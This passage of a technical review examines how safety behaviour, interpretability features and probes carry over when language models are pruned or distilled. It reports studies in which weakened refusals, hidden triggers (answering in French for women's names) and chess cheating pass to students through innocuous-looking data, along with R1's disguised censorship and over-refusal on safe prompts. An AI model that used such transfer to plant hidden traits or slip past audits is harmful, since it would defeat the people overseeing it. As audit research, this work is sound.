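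This reconciles the good transfer results with Duan's feature-by-feature measurements, in which most features in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B fell below the survival cutoff after much lighter magnitude pruning.

Gupte and colleagues ran one test that came closer to examining single features. They picked the feature that best separated examples of a known concept from other text and used it alone as a classifier. On the pruned model, the original SAE's best feature was right 76.8% of the time, and the new SAE's 74.8%. But they chose the features after pruning, so the result shows only that the original SAE still contains some useful feature for a concept, which may not be the one identified in the audit.

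### Counting the features that survive

Borobia and colleagues also trained a new SAE on every version of the model and searched it for each feature from the original model's SAE. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, at up to 60% sparsity, on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the new SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions.

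Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every reported comparison. The largest gap was in Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, where 79.4% of features survived with Wanda and 21.3% with magnitude pruning, a factor of 3.7. In Gemma 3 the factor was only 1.3, and Wanda damaged text prediction more than magnitude pruning did at 20% to 40% sparsity, even though it preserved more features.

One study of pruned models sorted each model's features into five equal groups by how often they fire. Its most surprising result was that rarely active features survived pruning far better than common ones.

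| Pruned copy | Rarest fifth surviving | Most common fifth surviving | Perplexity, original → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% | 17.7 → 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% | 17.7 → 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 17.7 → 2,583 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% | 64.2 → 34,020 |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features rely on weights that many features share, while rare ones rely on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to remove. They advise developers to check how often a safety-relevant feature fires, because rare features are more likely to survive pruning.

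Rare features may instead appear to survive pruning because of how the SAEs were trained. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, only 1% to 4% of features matched. Survival rates of 50% to 80% are possible only because the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same seed, and so from the same random directions. Training adjusts a feature in this type of SAE only on tokens where the feature is active. Rare features may therefore stay close to their starting directions in both SAEs and match regardless of how pruning changed the model.

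The last two rows fit this account, since a model that can no longer predict text is unlikely to have kept most of its specialised features. Measuring how far each feature moved from its starting direction during training would settle the question. Until someone does that, a feature's rarity is a poor reason to trust it in a pruned model.

Borobia and colleagues then tested whether features that survive pruning matter more to the model's output. They removed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model, so Borobia and colleagues conclude that how well a feature survives geometrically does not predict its causal importance.

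That conclusion may well be true, but a flawed baseline would also produce near-identical averages. The paper describes comparing the model's normal output with its output after replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature. The replacement alone changes the predictions, because these SAEs leave more than a third of the variance unexplained. That error is the same for every feature and could be much larger than the effect of removing one. Comparing the model's outputs using the reconstruction with and without the feature would cancel this error.

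An auditor who relies on a named feature can run that corrected test on both the original and the pruned model, using the original SAE on text that activates the feature. If removing the feature changes the two models' predictions in the same way, the finding still applies to the pruned copy, at least on that kind of text.

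## What safety behaviour a distilled student inherits

An auditor can look for the original model's features in a pruned version because it contains part of the original. A distilled student contains none of its teacher's weights and learns about the teacher only from its text or output probabilities. If that text contains no harmful requests, the student's training includes no examples of the teacher refusing them.

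DeepSeek's R1 shows how much of a teacher's safety training its distilled students can miss. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage. The students had no reinforcement-learning stage, so this training could reach them only through text that R1 wrote. An auditor should therefore ask which snapshot of the teacher wrote the students' training text, because an earlier snapshot would not have had this training.

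### Two parents and a sibling

Each R1 student has R1 as its teacher but got its starting weights from a different model. DeepSeek built R1 from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 shares no weights with any student in the table.

| Student | Starting weights | Chat model that researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
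| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

In each of the first five rows, the chat model and the student were trained from the same base model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that Qwen's and Llama's developers made the Instruct models by training these bases as assistants. An audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore covers neither the base model nor the teacher of the 8B student. Only the 70B student started from a model that had already learned to refuse.

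The 14B student's starting weights never had the assistant training that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct received, so if the student refuses less than that model, distillation did not cause the difference. The 70B student did start from its chat model, so comparing those two shows what distillation changed.

### How the students compare with their relatives

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students and their chat models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark with multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. The table lists the chat model's figure first, then the student's.

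| Student | Multiple choice correct | Risky questions refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

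Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made safety worse, comparing each student with a chat model that they call a "base model". Their multiple-choice results support this for four of the six pairs, and all six students were worse at recognising discrimination. But four students gave fewer harmful replies than their chat models. The 70B student, the only one with a true before-and-after comparison, got worse at recognising risky content while its rate of harmful replies halved. The percentages fit a set of 463 questions, so the number of harmful replies fell from 32 to 16, a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

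In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the teacher, R1, did better than every student on the open questions, refusing 67.6% of them and giving no harmful replies. Quoting R1's figures for a student would therefore overstate the student's safety, though not by much on this benchmark.

Distilled students do worse on other tests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the 70B student was consistently less safe than Llama-3.3, although it was safer on CHiSafetyBench's open questions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with matched chat models on the adversarial prompts in HADES. The chat models resisted 80% of attacks, and the distilled models resisted 20%. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement, since a student can refuse a plainly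 risky question and still comply with an adversarial one.

Kini and colleagues scored only the final answer. R1-style models write out their reasoning first, and a harmful instruction in that reasoning would not count. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, so an auditor whose product displays the reasoning should score both too.

The students can also refuse too much. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about historical events. According to *RealSafe-R1* (2025), the 1.5B student fully refused 18.0% of them, while the 14B and 32B students each refused 4.8%. Size alone may not explain the difference, because the 1.5B student started from a mathematics model and the other two did not. Extra safety training made the problem worse, reducing the share of safe prompts that the 8B student fully answered from 90.8% to 56.8%.

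### A habit that came from the teacher

R1 avoids some political topics that other companies' models discuss. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts on these topics. They first removed any prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, then kept those that R1 censored. In 97.3% of cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of openly refusing, so a test that searched for refusal phrases would have missed nearly all of the censorship. R1 skipped its usual reasoning both when it refused and when it gave a stock answer.

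*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found the same sign in a 70-billion-parameter R1, which must be the distilled Llama, given its size. When the model refused, its reasoning often stopped as soon as it began. Llama-3.3 has no separate reasoning phase, so this pattern almost certainly came from the distillation data. When the experimenters forced the reasoning to stop, the model refused only 3 of 100 harmless queries, so the missing reasoning seems to accompany refusals more than cause them.

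This example shows how an auditor can use a finding about the teacher to decide what to test in the student. Someone who knew only Llama would have had no reason to try these prompts. An auditor who knew about R1 would still have to run them on the student to learn how often it behaves the same way.

### Copying refusals is not enough

Including the teacher's refusals in the training data has failed to make students safe in at least two studies. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, against which jailbreaks succeeded only 3.1% of the time, and the students became less safe. One of the paper's hypotheses is that o1-mini's refusals depend on internal reasoning that the student never sees, so the student learns the wording without the judgement behind it.

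*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained R1 students on safe replies from R1, including the reasoning, but the students still produced harmful replies. The paper attributes this to risky patterns in the reasoning, such as never recognising that a request is harmful. Only 6.6% of the samples had none of these patterns, so a safe final answer is a poor test of whether a training example teaches safety.

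Distillation on harmless tasks can also weaken a student's existing refusal behaviour. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this in several model families, and the prompt template used in training made it worse. A good refusal score for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct therefore does not show an auditor that the R1-distilled student built from it refuses equally well. The paper's experiments trained only small LoRA adapters, so the size of the effect could differ when developers train all the weights.

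### Traits that the data do not show

Filtering the teacher's text for unwanted content does not solve the problem either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four steps:

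1. They used a system prompt to give the teacher a favourite animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the teacher's system prompt.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and counted the replies that named the animal.

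The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of replies, and the best student in this setup named it in 50.4%. The result depended on the rank of the LoRA add-on, which limits how many independent changes it can make to each weight matrix. The student named the wolf in 1.0% of replies at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

How often a student named the wolf also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of replies under that prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested it only with Qwen's default would have seen almost no sign of the behaviour, so the test has to use the system prompt that users get.

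### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which applies to one small training step. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and $\Delta$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by

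$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the product cannot be negative, the step never takes the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about.

Suppose a model's output on number lists is the sum of two weights, and the first weight also controls how often the model names cats. The teacher's first weight rises by 0.3 and its second by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.4. The student is trained to match that output and does so by raising each weight by 0.2. The weight that controls how often it names cats therefore rises, although the student was trained only on number lists.

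*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses Cloud and colleagues' small version of this experiment. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has spare outputs that nobody trains. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the spare outputs on random noise. It becomes able to recognise digits without ever seeing one, because both sets of outputs depend on the same inner layers.

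*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only near the shared starting point and does not ensure that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. The paper also gives no guarantee for models with different starting weights, where the same position in a weight matrix can have an unrelated function.

### How far the effect extends

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary for subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared weights are not necessary, although they help a great deal when the student learns from number lists. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models and measured the share that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put this share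 above 5%.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

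The last column leaves out students that failed to beat the controls, so the average effect across different models is even smaller. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled text, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This happened partly because the probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. Removing these names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

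Researchers also disagree about whether training all the weights has an effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which agrees with Nief and colleagues. Tang and colleagues found an effect in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. These results are mostly about animal preferences, and it is unclear which would hold for a commercial distillation run.

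This kind of transfer is probably weak in the R1 students, because they share no starting weights with R1 and DeepSeek trained them on R1's text, not its probabilities. They are more likely to have picked up habits that are visible in that text. The risk is greater when a developer trains the student on a large model's probabilities, or when teacher and student come from the same base, as when a developer repairs a pruned model by distilling the original into it.

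### When the trait is a safety failure

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a student can inherit a teacher's weakened refusals by training on its answers to harmless prompts. They weakened the teacher's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction at various strengths, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the teacher's answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They used GPT-4.1 to judge how often each model gave an unsafe reply to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

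| Steering strength | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the student's rise divided by the teacher's. At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's rate rose by 54 points and its teacher's by 88, a ratio of 0.61. The control students hardly changed, so fine-tuning on harmless answers did little damage by itself here.

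The experiment doesn't show that the refusal direction itself passed to the student. Steering may have made the teacher's ordinary answers visibly less cautious, or simply worse, and either could weaken a student's refusals. König and colleagues acknowledge that they did not steer with random directions, a control that would separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who checked only that the prompts were harmless would have approved the data.

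Students can also inherit more complicated traits from a teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task, then used number lists it had generated to train students from the same base model. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of these prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Ordinary safety tests would not reveal such a trigger unless their prompts happened to include it.

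In the same paper, a teacher that had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network passed on part of this skill to students trained to match its probabilities. Students trained on text sampled from the teacher learned only the format of the answers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that an AI agent acquired its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from safe task records, even after keyword filtering.

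### Suppressed knowledge can stay behind

Distillation can also leave out knowledge that the teacher still has. Unlearning usually hides knowledge without erasing it, which is why 4-bit rounding can bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student receives the hidden knowledge.

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, then applied standard unlearning methods to suppress the Korean. They trained a student with random starting weights to match the unlearned model's output probabilities. The student learned English but, like its teacher, was poor at Korean. To look for hidden knowledge, they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The teacher recovered its Korean quickly, while the student learned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never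 seen Korean. They found the same pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division in another model, although it was weaker for one unlearning method.

A second experiment shows how much the starting weights matter. Lee and colleagues trained two students to copy a model that had never seen Korean, starting one from random weights and the other from the model that knew Korean. Both matched their teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the student that started from the Korean-speaking model learned Korean far faster afterwards. Comparing the students' behaviour before that training would not have revealed that one still had most of what it needed to write Korean.

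Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. More damage made the knowledge harder to recover but required more training. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, it slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about 5%.

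A student with random starting weights should also be safer to quantize, because it has no earlier version with the removed knowledge for rounding to restore, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. This protection doesn't cover knowledge already in a student's starting weights. If DeepSeek had removed dangerous knowledge from R1 before distilling it, a student built from Qwen could still have had that knowledge from Qwen's original training.

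The two lines of research are consistent. The number lists passed on a trait because the trait was active in the teacher and slightly changed everything the teacher wrote. Unlearning had made the teacher's Korean inactive, so its outputs contained little that a student with random weights could use to rebuild it.

### Which findings apply to the student

Most findings about a relative tell an auditor what to test. A few are evidence about the student itself.

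| Finding | Use for the student |
|---|---|
| The teacher refuses harmful requests | Reason to test only |
| The teacher has a bias, an unsafe habit or a hidden trigger | Strong reason to test, especially if both models share a base |
| The teacher lacks some dangerous knowledge | No evidence, unless the student started from random weights |
| The starting model has dangerous knowledge | Evidence that the student probably still has it |
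| The starting model refuses harmful requests | Reason to test, because distillation can erode refusals |
| A sibling chat model refuses harmful requests | A useful comparison, but not evidence |
| The training text contains an unwanted behaviour | Evidence that the student may show it, but its absence does not clear the student |

The auditor can give the student, the teacher and the chat model the same prompts and compare their responses in pairs, as with a quantized build. Base models such as Llama-3.1-8B make poor comparisons for refusal because nobody has trained them to answer as assistants. The prompts should cover every known failure of the teacher, including any trigger it requires, since *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors more readily than its correct answers. To check for hidden knowledge,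 the auditor should try to restore it by fine-tuning a copy of the student, because prompts alone could not have distinguished Lee and colleagues' two students.

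## Reusing probes, features and circuits on distilled students

Whether an existing probe or SAE fits a distilled student depends on which model it was trained on. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same number of layers and the same activation size as Llama-3.1-8B, its starting model, so a probe trained on that base runs on the student unchanged. A probe trained on the teacher, R1, doesn't fit because R1's activation vectors have a different length. To use it, an auditor must first learn a map between the two models' activations, and a flexible map can make a useless probe appear to work.

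### Probes from the student's starting model

The most direct test of the first case is a single-author preprint by Tsatsos, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to the R1 student and the developer's own chat model, both built from the same base.

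The training prompts came from XSTest, which contains safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about killing a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that he had left out of its training. He also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe one, had rotated in each new model.

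| Base model | AUC on the base | R1 student: old probe | R1 student: own probe | Rotation | Chat model: old probe | Chat model: own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
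| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

On XSTest, the old probe's AUC on the students differed from its AUC on the base by −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other benchmarks, the difference ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The 95% intervals on XSTest include losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts.

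The old probe still did worse than a new one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Its AUC held up partly because the new models separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their bases do, though the old probe captures only some of that improvement.

### Why a 35° rotation costs so little

Tsatsos compares the results with a simple prediction. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts have normal distributions with the same spread, and let $d'$ be the distance between their means divided by that spread. Then

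$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{d'_{\text{old probe}}}{d'_{\text{own probe}}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the safety direction rotates by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the old probe sees the gap between the means at an angle, so it keeps a share $\cos\theta$. At 35.1° that is 82%.

Losing 18% of the separation lowers AUC only slightly. The Llama student's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. Keeping 82% of that gives a $d'$ of 1.71 and a predicted AUC of 0.886. The old probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

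On all four students, the old probe kept more of the best new probe's separation than the angle predicted (88% to 98%, against 82% to 86%). This may be because changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its scores. Suppose the base model separates the two kinds of prompt by 3 units along one axis, the only one the probe uses, and distillation adds a gap of 2.1 units along a perpendicular axis. The safety direction rotates by 35°, but the old probe's scores stay the same. If prompts have a spread of 1 unit along both axes, the best new probe reaches a separation (gap divided by spread) of 3.66, and the old probe keeps 82% of that. If the spread along the second axis is 2 units, the new gap is less useful, so the best new probe reaches only 3.18 and the old one keeps 94%.

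Tsatsos also suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't use, but he treats the pattern as exploratory. It rests on four students, and among the chat models, two kept more than predicted and two kept less.

Distillation also rotates directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by amounts comparable to the safety rotation. An auditor who measures a rotation of 35° should therefore test the old probe before discarding it.

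### Limits of the base-model result

A probe that still works after distillation may be relying on the wording of the prompts rather than the property it is meant to detect. On XSTest, the best classifier that saw only the prompt text had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. On the second set, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. Llama's probe was only 0.03 better than the text classifier.

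At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the R1 students. AUC barely changed, so the threshold needs resetting after distillation, as it sometimes does after quantization.

These probes were trained on each student's starting model, so the study provides no evidence that a probe trained on R1 would work on its students. It is also weak evidence about probes trained on the chat model, the kind many auditors will have. Llama's chat model rotated by 24° from the shared base and the R1 student by 35°, so the angle between the two could be anywhere from 11° to 59°.

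Tsatsos also tested every model without a chat template, so an auditor should repeat the test with the template used in deployment. The labels describe the prompts, not the models' replies, as in Duan's quantization tests.

### Features that carry over, and features that are new

SAEs give similar results when moved from a base model to a chat model. Tsatsos cites an experiment in which researchers replaced one layer's activations in the Mistral-7B chat model with an SAE's reconstruction of them. An SAE trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's prediction loss, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model.

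These percentages make the SAEs look better than they are, because 0% is the model's loss with that layer's activations set to zero. Mistral's loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activations zeroed, so these percentages mean that both SAEs raised the loss by roughly 0.1. The experimenters also excluded unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which neither SAE could reconstruct in the other model. The same method failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights.

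As with pruned models, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the features have changed. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 in which base-model SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The base-model features remained relevant but fired in different patterns.

An old SAE may also have no feature for something the student learned during distillation. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for such additions in the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students of R1. They used a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one shared list of features for two models and gives each feature a separate output direction in each model. If $n_B$ and $n_S$ are the sizes of a feature's direction in the base and the student, its score is

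$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{n_S}{n_B+n_S}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means only the student does. A feature with size 1 in the teacher and 3 in the student scores 0.75.

Most features scored close to 0.5. The student-specific features included one for doubting a previous step, often marked by the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. The average score was highest for the 14B model, so an audit of the base model may miss more in larger students. Adding a single feature's direction could make a student produce very long reasoning about a trivial sum, or reach its conclusion sooner.

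Baek and Tegmark also removed features that scored above 0.5 and fired often on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The student became much less likely to produce those words, while the base hardly changed. Part of this difference comes from how the features were chosen, because high-scoring features contribute less to the base. Removing features that score below 0.5 would be a useful control.

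Baek and Tegmark's training method may make shared features look specific to one model. It penalises the size of each feature's directions, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that penalties of this kind can have that effect. The features may also respond to words rather than reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which inserting a few cue words into text that contained no reasoning made many SAE "reasoning" features fire.

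Kim and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the weights. They trained LoRA adapters for three small students on long solutions from reasoning models and found a set of directions that the adapters shared. Removing these directions reduced the frequency of words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of its former level. But removing random directions of the same overall size often worked nearly as well, so in most of these students the result doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the shared directions in particular.

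### Mapping between models of different width

If teacher and student have activation vectors of different lengths, the auditor can run the same texts through both and fit a linear map from the student's activations $h_S$ to the teacher's $h_T$:

$$\min_{M,\,c}\; \sum_i \left\| h_T(x_i) - M h_S(x_i) - c \right\|^2 + \lambda \|M\|^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $M$ small. The teacher's probe, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, then scores the mapped activation:

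$$s(x) = w \cdot \big(M h_S(x) + c\big) + b = (M^{\top} w)\cdot h_S(x) + (w \cdot c + b)$$

If a matrix $M$ estimates the teacher's vectors from the student's, a teacher probe with weights $w$ becomes an ordinary probe on the student with weights $M^{\top}w$. Suppose the teacher's vectors have three numbers and the student's have two, and $M$ estimates the teacher's numbers as the student's first number, its second number, and the average of the two. A teacher probe with weights (1, 0, 2) then becomes a student probe with weights (2, 1).

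To reuse a steering vector, the auditor needs a map fitted in the other direction, from teacher to student. The auditor multiplies the vector by the map's matrix and leaves out the offset, because a steering vector is a change in the activations rather than a position.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the transfer of probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps for the transfer on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text.

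A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. An AUC of 0.97 would therefore fall to between 0.88 and 0.93. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of positive cases detected at a 1% false-alarm rate would drop from about 63% to between 25% and 40%. This is a serious loss for an alarm, but the probe could still help rank cases for a human reviewer.

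Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the matching probe did. The map may be part of the reason, since it explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new Wikipedia text but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the concepts.

An auditor shouldn't use a transferred probe as a steering vector. Even within one model, steering along the best probe direction for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means.

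The three models come from different developers. A student trained on its teacher's outputs may resemble its teacher more closely than these models resemble each other, so these figures may understate how well findings transfer to a distilled student.

### When the map learns the concept

The equation for $M$ hides a problem. Put the student's activations on the fitting texts into the rows of a matrix $H_S$ and the teacher's into $H_T$, with the averages subtracted. The transferred probe is then

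$$M^{\top} w = \left(H_S^{\top} H_S + \lambda I\right)^{-1} H_S^{\top} \,(H_T w)$$

The last factor, $H_T w$, is the list of the teacher probe's scores on those texts, up to a constant. The auditor would get the same probe by training a regression on the student to predict those scores. If the fitting texts are harmful and harmless requests, the teacher's scores serve as labels for a new probe, and a high AUC shows no more than it would for any refitted probe.

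Several checks can reveal how much the map contributes:

- **Neutral fitting text.** Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps without any concept labels. This helps, but Wikipedia also describes crimes and weapons, so the auditor should remove passages that clearly involve the concept.
- **A random direction.** The auditor sends a random teacher direction through the same map. If it separates harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as the real probe, the result says little about the probe.
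- **A more restricted map.** An orthogonal map can rotate activations but cannot stretch a weak direction into a strong one. Sadeghi and Becker used one as a control.
- **Word counts.** The auditor fits the map from word counts instead of the student's activations. If the probe works equally well, the result may depend only on the vocabulary of the prompts.

A map can also be fitted without prompts. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits one on the unembedding vectors, which a model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The map transferred steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8B model, where they had similar effects in most cases. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) similarly used word embeddings to transfer a steering matrix from GPT2-large to models with 124 million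 to 6 billion parameters.

Results from maps fitted on activations are uneven. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between, so an average success rate would be a bad guide to any one vector. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered large models with vectors from small ones, and mapping a vector's SAE feature values worked better than mapping the activation itself.

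Most of these experiments move tools from a smaller model to a larger one. An auditor with findings about a large teacher needs to move them to a smaller student, which may have no directions corresponding to some of the teacher's.

### Which parts of a circuit survive

A circuit analysis is a stronger claim than a probe result, because it identifies which components do which job. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) tested whether a teacher's circuits also describe its student. The main comparison was between the 12-layer GPT2 and the 6-layer DistilGPT2, which was trained to match GPT2's output probabilities.

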